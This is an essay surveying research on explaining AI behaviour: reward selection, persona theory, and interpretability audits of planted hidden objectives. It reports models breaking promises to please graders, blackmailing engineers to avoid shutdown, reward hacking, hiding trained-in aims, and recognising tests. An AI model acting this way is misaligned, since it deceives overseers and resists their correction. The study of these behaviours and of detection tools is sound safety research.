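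At the computational level, researchers can describe the problem a modern assistant solves as predicting text, earning reward or acting as a certain kind of character, because the assistant has been through several kinds of training. Each description has led to testable predictions.

### Predicting the next word

Language models are first trained to predict text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that this training should still affect a model's behaviour when people use it for something else. They predicted, for example, that a model would make more mistakes when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text.

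They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, so a program that followed those steps reliably would do equally well on sensible and strange messages. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

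Bayes' rule shows why this might happen:

P(message | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | message) × P(message)

The first term on the right measures how well a possible message fits the letters of the cipher, and the second measures how likely the message was to begin with. Suppose a model decodes imperfectly, so the letters favour the right word over a wrong one by only three to one. If the wrong word is ten times as common in that position, the combined odds are ten to three in favour of the wrong word. With perfect decoding, the first term would be zero for every wrong message, and it would not matter how common the words were.

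In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the test on o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It got 92% right on the most likely messages and 47% on the least likely. Both scores were much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them had not closed. A model that can write and run code can avoid the problem, since a few lines of code will decode any shift cipher. The lasting part of the prediction is about which errors a model makes when its decoding is unreliable, so it can't be tested on a model that no longer makes errors on this task.

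It is less clear that the errors come from next-word training in particular. People also recognise common words more easily than rare ones in noisy speech, and anyone decoding a message by hand will be tempted to guess a familiar word. The argument from Bayes' rule implies that any system that combines uncertain evidence with knowledge of what is common should err in the same direction. Because this argument would apply to people and to networks of many designs, it is a better candidate for a general principle, but the cipher results are then weaker evidence for an explanation that refers only to how language models are trained.

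The account explains failures better than successes. McCoy and colleagues point out that if we regard these models as predictors of the next word, it is remarkable that they can decode a cipher at all. We cannot infer from the training objective that a network will learn a procedure for shifting letters, or which procedure it will learn. McCoy and colleagues also count the network's architecture, meaning the way its parts are connected, as part of the problem a model has to solve, along with the training task and the data. This is sensible because the architecture affects what is easy to learn, but it adds a fact about how the system is built to an explanation that was supposed to start from the problem.

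### Being selected for reward

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and an automated grader scores each attempt. The training program changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This resembles Skinner's account of the pigeon, whose behaviour becomes more frequent because of its consequences. It also raises a difficulty that Skinner preferred to avoid, which is that different learned behaviours can earn the same reward. In one well-known experiment, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level during training. The agent learned to run right, which had earned the same reward as seeking the coin, and it kept running right when experimenters moved the coin.

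Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to work out which motives such training favours. They use "cognitive pattern" for a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. They mainly argue that a cognitive pattern gains influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it.

Their example is an AI that writes code and earns reward for passing tests and for a good score from a second model. Some of the tests contain mistakes. An AI that tries to write correct code, as its developers intended, will fail the mistaken tests and lose reward. Three other kinds of AI could earn the maximum:

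- One that seeks reward, or something closely tied to it.
- One with some long-term goal of its own, which earns reward because it needs developers to deploy it.
- One with a patchwork of narrow habits that between them cover every training task.

All three would behave alike in training but might differ afterwards. For example, developers could credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. An AI that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse.

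Biologists' standard equation for competition between two types gives a simple version of the selection argument. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that show some trait, R₁ the average reward for those attempts and R₀ the average reward for the rest:

change in p = η × p × (1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀)

Here η sets the speed of learning. If attempts with the trait get 0.2 more reward on average and η is 1, the trait gains about 0.2 percentage points per step when it appears in 1% of attempts, but 5 points when it appears in half. A trait that never appears cannot spread, however much reward it would bring. Mallen and Shlegeris give this as a likely reason why many models finish training without learning certain ways to cheat that never appeared in their attempts.

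*Physics of RL* (2026) develops a similar equation to work out when a model will start to reason about its reward. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, each with a trick that works only there. If the total amount of training is fixed, each trick gets a hundredth of the practice, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards may get practice on every task. In the simulations, a habit that was very rare at the start could still outcompete the tricks if the tasks were varied enough. This result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about the grader improves scores on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the tricks do. The equation also treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, though real attempts may be partly reward-seeking.

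Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general treatment. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework leads to the same prediction, that more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward, even if the amount of computation stays the same. The team checked the framework against real training of several models. Most earlier discussion had relied on verbal arguments, which are difficult to test against one another.

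### Changing what a model expects its grader to reward

If a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers want behave identically in training, researchers need a situation in which the two would behave differently. Psychologists studying how fielders catch a ball had the same problem, and solved it by changing the ball's flight. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model had learned about its grader.

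They could have written the grader's preferences in the instructions, but a capable model may disbelieve what it reads there or recognise a test. Instead they trained two copies of each model on invented articles, textbooks and news reports. One copy learned that the grader rewards some feature of the model's work and that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy learned the reverse. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as a difference between two rates:

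grader gap = rate of the feature when only the grader favours it − rate of the feature when only the other party favours it

The gap is zero if neither party affects the model's output, and negative if the output favours the other party. Because both copies are given text about the same features, the comparison also controls for the simpler explanation that text about a feature makes a model produce more of it.

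The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They began with harmless programming style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and an invented European regulation, the gap changed comparatively little. A general increase in obedience would have affected both comparisons.

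In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

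The later version already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader would reward honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the largest gap was always for the party that the version had been trained to please. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A version of the model Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat less thoroughly changed much less.

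This is unusually good evidence for an explanation of behaviour without a mechanism. The researchers named something that the behaviour depends on, changed it, and measured the result, as Woodward's account of explanation requires. They did this by altering the weights, but they did not have to identify which weights mattered or what those weights computed. They also did not have to trust the model's own explanation of its behaviour. In a separate set of tests, two versions of o3 acted on what a grader seemed to want in 39% to 42% of cases, but mentioned graders in their written reasoning in only 30% to 32%.

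The evidence that training on reward generally has this effect is much weaker. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, or the model may have learned too little about graders to aim at them. The selection argument allows for any of these explanations, so the result does not refute it, but the argument also gave no prediction for Olmo in advance. Even within o3, the trend was stronger on some tasks than others.

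### What selection leaves open

Mallen and Shlegeris say that reward alone does not determine the outcome of training, because several motives can earn the maximum reward and models rarely earn it. Much also depends on the prior, their term for everything that makes some patterns more likely than others before reward has its effect, such as earlier training on text or a bias towards simple solutions. The order of events can matter too, because a model penalised for a crude form of cheating may never try a subtler form that would have been rewarded. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the most important omission from their account is how an AI's own reflection affects its motives.

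Behavioural explanations can also explain too much. Mallen and Shlegeris use motives only to model an AI's inputs and outputs, and do not claim that anything resembling a motive exists inside it. They acknowledge that any behaviour can be explained this way, since one can always credit an AI with a motive to do exactly what it did in each situation. The matching law has the same problem unless researchers measure value separately. A motive becomes informative only when it covers many situations and someone uses it to predict behaviour in a new one, as Højmark and colleagues did.

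The principle of selection does not depend on architecture. The equation for p applies equally to a network, a pigeon or a population of moths, as long as success makes a trait more common. But the available traits depend on the system, and the equation does not specify them. *Physics of RL* also needs figures for how quickly a skill improves and how far it carries over to other tasks, and these are unlikely to be the same for every kind of network.

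Another proposed principle concerns the order in which behaviour develops. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that agents will move from simple strategies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, where regret is how far an agent's reward falls short of the best possible. In a small grid world, regret fell in sudden steps while a measure of complexity rose in steps at the same moments. This confirmed the prediction, but a grid world is far simpler than anything a language model deals with. For a network, the measure of complexity also depends on how regret changes as the weights change. The rule may be general, but applying it to a particular network requires information about its weights as well as its behaviour.

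### Playing a character

Another kind of explanation starts with the text that language models learn from. All sorts of people wrote that text, so a model that predicts it well must be able to continue a sentence as a kindly doctor or a swindler would. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested understanding a chatbot's conversation as role play. Later training makes one role, the helpful assistant, much more likely than the others. In Anthropic's version of this idea, the persona selection model, training selects for the sort of assistant that would give the answers in the training data.

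If this is right, training on one narrow kind of behaviour should affect others, because a character who does one thing is likely to do certain other things too. A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues fits this well. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not warn the user. About a fifth of the model's replies to a selected set of questions unrelated to code were then alarming. It said, for instance, that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but only a malicious or careless assistant would give it without warning to someone who had not asked for it.

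The result surprised the researchers, so the persona account did not predict it. Developers have since used the same reasoning to prevent such effects. If they tell a model during training that a form of cheating is acceptable, its cheating is weaker evidence of what kind of assistant it is. Højmark and colleagues describe this technique, inoculation prompting, as a partial remedy that can still leave unwanted effects.

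*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that is closer to practical use. Anthropic had found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models on similar dilemmas improved their scores on the original dilemmas, but not on separate audits of their behaviour. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas worked better, and reduced its own misbehaviour on the original dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why.

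These results fit a persona theory, but they don't exclude other explanations. Giving good advice and refusing to blackmail someone are different tasks, and a single character would do both. However, the models might instead have learned to think through ethical problems more carefully, whoever faces them, which would help with both tasks without any change of character.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, made a more controlled comparison. Before teaching two models how to behave, they trained each on documents about a different model specification, which is a developer's description of the assistant it wants. The later training on behaviour was identical, but the two models could still adopt different values. The persona account can explain this difference, because the documents gave each model a different idea of what kind of assistant would behave that way.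 An account based only on the examples of behaviour cannot, since both models were trained on the same ones.

### Traits that survive in harmless data

Developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one, called the teacher. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that removing the answers that show a bad trait is a surprisingly poor way to keep that trait out of the new model. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario and was confused about the date. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not.

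One explanation is that the remaining answers, though harmless, still show what sort of assistant wrote them. This is the persona account again, only one of seven hypotheses that Engels and Nanda discuss. Another is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described in 2025. They gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, also became fonder of owls, even though a human reader would find nothing about owls in the lists.

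The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student had started from the same weights. The same numbers usually did nothing to a student built on a different model. If the numbers carried a description of the teacher, any model that processes text well should have been able to pick it up. The teacher's character is therefore not enough to predict whether the fondness will spread. One also has to know whether the two networks share an origin, but not what their weights do.

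The persona account also depends on how a system was trained. It should apply to any architecture that has learned from large amounts of human writing, but it cannot explain the foragers in ForageWorld, which were not trained on text. Even for language models, it does not specify how strong a character is. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) warns that the persona a model acquires when it learns to follow instructions may not remain stable under later reinforcement learning. The o3 versions that sided with their grader had received no safety training, so they do not show how a model with a well-established character would have behaved.

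### Two descriptions of one model

Reward-seeking and character can both describe the same system. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model studied at Anthropic that cheated for reward when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation. Højmark and colleagues likewise say that a model may seek reward on one kind of task and not on another. A persona theorist could say that this model plays a different character when it codes, and a selection theorist could say that training rewarded different habits in the two settings. Unless the two theorists say beforehand which new situations will count as coding, they will make the same predictions.

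Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suspects that current terms for language models are holding the science back, and proposes looking for terms that correspond better to how training changes a model. Buzsáki had a similar complaint about "attention" and "volition", but he wanted to take new terms from the brain's activity, whereas Betley would take them from the learning process, which biologists can seldom observe so closely. Betley proposes the term "cognitive pattern", in Mallen and Shlegeris's sense of a computation inside the AI. Researchers can infer such a pattern from behaviour, much as Mendel inferred his factors from counts of peas, but confirming that a model contains one computation rather than several that usually act together would require evidence from inside the network.

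## What can inspecting an AI system's internals reveal that its behaviour cannot?

Suppose a hospital tests an AI model that comments on doctors' treatment plans. The model might aim to give correct advice, or it might aim to agree with the doctor. If every plan in the test is sound, the model will approve all of them in either case, and the hospital will not find out which aim it has until a doctor makes a mistake.

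The hospital could add some bad plans to the test, if someone thought of it. Rare faults are harder to catch. If a model goes wrong in one conversation in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that a random sample of 1,000 will contain no faults. A model may also respond differently to tests. A version that corrected doctors only when a case looked like an exam question, and flattered them the rest of the time, would pass even with the bad plans included. More tests would expose it only if the hospital could make them look like ordinary work.

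Interpretability researchers try to get round this by examining a model's internal activity and learned weights. Anthropic did so in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did well on tests for misbehaviour but often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers found patterns of internal activity that went with recognising a test, suppressed them and ran the tests again. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discusses this work as an influential case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Suppressing a pattern is the AI counterpart of silencing a circuit, and it has the same weakness, because it may disturb other patterns. But the experiment gave some evidence about what the model would do if it did not treat the situation as a test, and such evidence is very hard to get by talking to the model.

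A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that can detect this. A language model's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. One copy of the model learns to describe the list in words, and another learns to rebuild the list from those words alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the words have to carry information about the activity. Anthropic applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release, and some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test although its output did not say so. The team checked such findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training does not directly reward true descriptions, and a misleading one might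 still help the second copy rebuild the list.

### Searching for a planted objective

To measure how much internal access helps, researchers need a model with a hidden aim that somebody already knows. Samuel Marks and colleagues made one in 2025. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second program that scores the chatbot's answers. The team trained a language model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws, and it also exploited others that it had not practised, as if it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The team also trained it not to reveal this aim.

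Four teams investigated the model without knowing about its hidden objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it.

The game does not separate the value of looking inside a model from the value of reading its training data, because the successful teams could do both. The invented documents in that data described the flaws outright, and some teams found them using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many components, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The game also had only one team without access, and that team might have been unlucky.

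Human teams cannot play such a game twice, because they know the answer after the first round. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the job to an AI agent instead. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. Every version was then trained not to confess to it, by either a milder or a tougher method. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

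| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| An internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| A second AI that wrote varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A second AI that wrote varied prompts to make the model produce the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI that wrote varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

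The three best tools were all behavioural, and put the model in situations that an ordinary conversation never creates. One version of the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the agent made it write the user's side of a conversation, the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how it treated researchers from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. None of the internal tools helped with this behaviour.

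Internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. The agent found one such version's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs when it used ordinary conversation alone. It found the bias in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, because the tool picked out components related to AI governance, and in 14 with a tool that describes internal activity in words. With the best behavioural tools, it found the bias in 15. On versions with the tougher training, internal tools slightly lowered the agent's average success rate.

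Some of these failures were the agent's fault. One version of the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only matched the tests. The sparse autoencoder identified components for the format of competition problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might use the same evidence better. Using a different benchmark, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents given their text descriptions investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without them, and could succeed without the model's training data. Which kind of method does better may therefore keep changing as the tools and agents improve.

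How well an internal tool performs on these test models also depends on how researchers plant the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two published collections of altered models and found that the training had damaged many of them. Some had learned to give one-word answers about whether to buy a car, and could no longer explain a decision. In one collection of 19 models, a simple internal tool did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Such damage can make the tool look worse than it is. Planting can also leave unusually obvious traces in a model's activity, which exaggerate how well other internal tools work. Nobody knows which of these test models most resembles a powerful model whose faults arose by accident.

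Internal evidence has a clearer advantage when the question is what a model has learned rather than what it outputs. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to hack computers. If the model then gets questions about hacking wrong, it may have lost the knowledge or only stopped using it in its answers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons before and after this treatment and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This matters to anyone releasing the model, because somebody may find a way to recover hidden knowledge.

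Companies also want to catch bad behaviour as it happens. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating for reward, and describes using probes (simple detectors that read a model's activity) to pick it up in real time. These detectors can be useful whether or not the model knows anything. But the title's claim that models "know" needs more evidence than a signal that appears when they cheat, just as crediting monkeys with understanding needed more evidence than mirror neurons.

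### What ape-language research got wrong

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise such language more broadly. They examine claims that AI models "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals people did not intend, and compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Many people took this for a new phrase, although Washoe could have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who began as an enthusiast, recorded and tallied every exchange between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, consisted of repeated requests for an orange, with none of the structure of language.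 Terrace proposed that Nim had learned only that making plenty of signs brings rewards sooner.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar mistakes in research on scheming. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep machines out. But a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing. In a study of chess, researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, though the model might have just played badly. (Summerfield and colleagues accept the result for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.) In other experiments, researchers gave a model two conflicting goals and reported that it sometimes followed the more alarming one. The same inconsistency would not have caused concern if the goals had been about which dessert to recommend.

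Critics also object to the claim that models know when they are being evaluated. In the experiment behind that claim, models read conversation transcripts and judged, better than chance, which ones came from tests. But a program can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The criticism of the experiment was fair, though the later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly answers it, because suppressing internal activity linked to test recognition changed how the model itself behaved.

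A researcher who tries to break a model can reply that control conditions are not always necessary. If a developer says that its model never blackmails anyone, one case of blackmail refutes the claim, however contrived the scenario. But that case does not show why the model did it or how often it would do it in ordinary use.

The history of ape language research supports careful behavioural research more than it supports looking inside. Terrace reached his conclusions about Nim without recording from Nim's brain. Behavioural tests also explained Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early twentieth century for apparently doing arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions to which they did not know the answer, and Hans failed, which showed that he had been responding to unintended cues from people nearby. Internal tools can also make over-interpretation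 easier. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, models with the internal adjustment for honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. A researcher who looks for "deception" inside a network has to start from examples of it, so defining deception loosely will make the detector imprecise.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even a complete record of a network does not guarantee a single explanation of it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking whether only the left input is 1 or only the right input is 1.

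The network had two inner layers of three neurons each, small enough for the team to test every circuit. A circuit is a part of the network that connects inputs to the output. The team found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were computing, giving roughly 45,500 explanations in total.

The team then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and looking for neurons that matched the steps of each. They checked that changing those neurons altered the output as the procedure required. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each procedure, so the interventions did not identify the real procedure as they were supposed to.

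Larger networks had more explanations. When the team increased each inner layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by searching for circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when one network had to learn several tasks at once, which is mildly encouraging for language models, since they perform many tasks. But a bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers.

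Méloux and colleagues knew every weight in their one network but could not settle on a single simplified description of it. This problem differs from the one in lobsters, where many circuits can produce the same rhythm. Part of the difficulty may come from the task, since exclusive-or has only four combinations of inputs and so rules out very few explanations. A network might also do the same job in two places at once, in which case two explanations could each be partly right.

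Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness might not matter if an explanation helps people to predict and control the network. That would be enough for an engineer who wants to correct a known fault, but not for the hospital if its model seeks correct advice according to one explanation and approval according to another. Two explanations that fit everything measured so far can still imply different behaviour in an untested case, so internal evidence can share the main weakness of behavioural evidence.

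In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued more generally that it may be impossible to compress a huge network into an account short enough for a person to grasp, and that years of work on individual mechanisms had produced little of practical use. They wanted AI researchers to begin at a higher level, as meteorologists do when they study the weather without tracking every molecule. This resembles the behaviour-first view, but the approach they favour still studies internal activity, by reading and altering patterns spread across many neurons.

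### Are single neurons readable after all?

Much of the pessimism about explaining behaviour through mechanisms came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space, an idea called superposition. They built tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

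In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers behind that early work, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main examples. The cat-and-car neuron, for instance, responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Cammarata also counts each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles", and estimates that in one open language model roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Some jobs look unrelated until you see how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

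Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. Behavioural researchers have the same trouble deciding where one behaviour ends and another begins, so examining neurons does not remove the need to choose categories.

Several other studies point the same way:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activity in the specialised sections of a language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. From a short written description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
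- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron fires for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, but each time it adds the name "John".
- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the components of sparse autoencoders do.

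If these results hold up, researchers can often study a network's own parts without first translating them into something else, but the number of parts is still an obstacle. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person could read the label on every one and still not see how they produce the next word. Similarly, Jonas and Kording's complete description of their chip's transistors did not by itself show how the chip worked.

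*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could know what most parts respond to and still know very little about how they work together.

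Anthropic's interpretability team has stopped putting most of its effort into a complete account of models' mechanisms. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritises work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Full descriptions of mechanisms have proved difficult, whereas translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

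One of Lindsey's reasons for urgency is that behaviour may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models write down less of their reasoning, people who study only the output have less evidence. But a translation of internal activity is not a mechanism in the sense Craver or Bechtel requires. An auditor may learn from it that a model is treating a situation as a test without learning which weights make it do so, or how.

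### How far the comparison with brains goes

Neuroscientists usually record from a small fraction of the neurons in a brain, whereas anyone with a model's weights can record all of its activity. Henry (2026) points out in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that a model is a black box only to people without that access, and that people who have it must still understand what they see. Full access helps the mechanism-first side because critics can no longer blame its failures on missing data. It also makes those failures stronger evidence against that side, as with exclusive-or.

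The ability to copy a model helps research on both mechanisms and behaviour. A researcher can disable some neurons in one copy, leave another untouched, and give both the same task. Any difference in behaviour must result from the change, although, as with the silenced rats, the cause may be that disabling those neurons disrupted other parts. Behavioural researchers gain at least as much, because they can give a model two versions of a question with no memory of the first when it answers the second, which is impossible with a monkey.

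The ability to rerun training is a reason to favour explanations based on training and selection. But few organisations can afford to retrain the largest models even once, so outsiders mostly have to experiment on smaller or open ones.

An AI model has no evolutionary history of its own and no natural habitat, so behaviour-first researchers lose their best guide to which behaviours matter. Krakauer and colleagues ask what a behaviour does for an animal in its natural life. Hunting matters to a zebrafish because a fish that cannot hunt will starve. An auditor has no comparable way to tell whether a model's habit of adding chocolate to recipes is a harmless oddity or a sign of a more general aim. Ordinary use is the closest equivalent to a habitat, but it changes with every product and may have done little to shape the model. Mechanism-first researchers have the same problem, because a list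 of neurons does not show which behaviours matter either. People have to decide that, usually by asking what harm a behaviour could do.

Companies also replace their models within months, while a fly's circuits will be much the same in ten years. So a detailed circuit diagram of one model may not apply to the next. This favours behavioural tests, which researchers can repeat on a new model straight away, and internal tools they can quickly retrain.

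Language models may recognise when they are being tested, and this is the difference from animals that most favours inspecting their internals. Animals also behave oddly in laboratories, as the gambling macaques may have done, but experimenters can often solve this by letting them move and forage more naturally. Making a test look more natural is not always enough for a language model, which may have learned from many descriptions of how people test such models. Researchers still need behavioural evidence to check an internal sign of test recognition, by showing that the model acts differently when the sign is present or when they suppress it.
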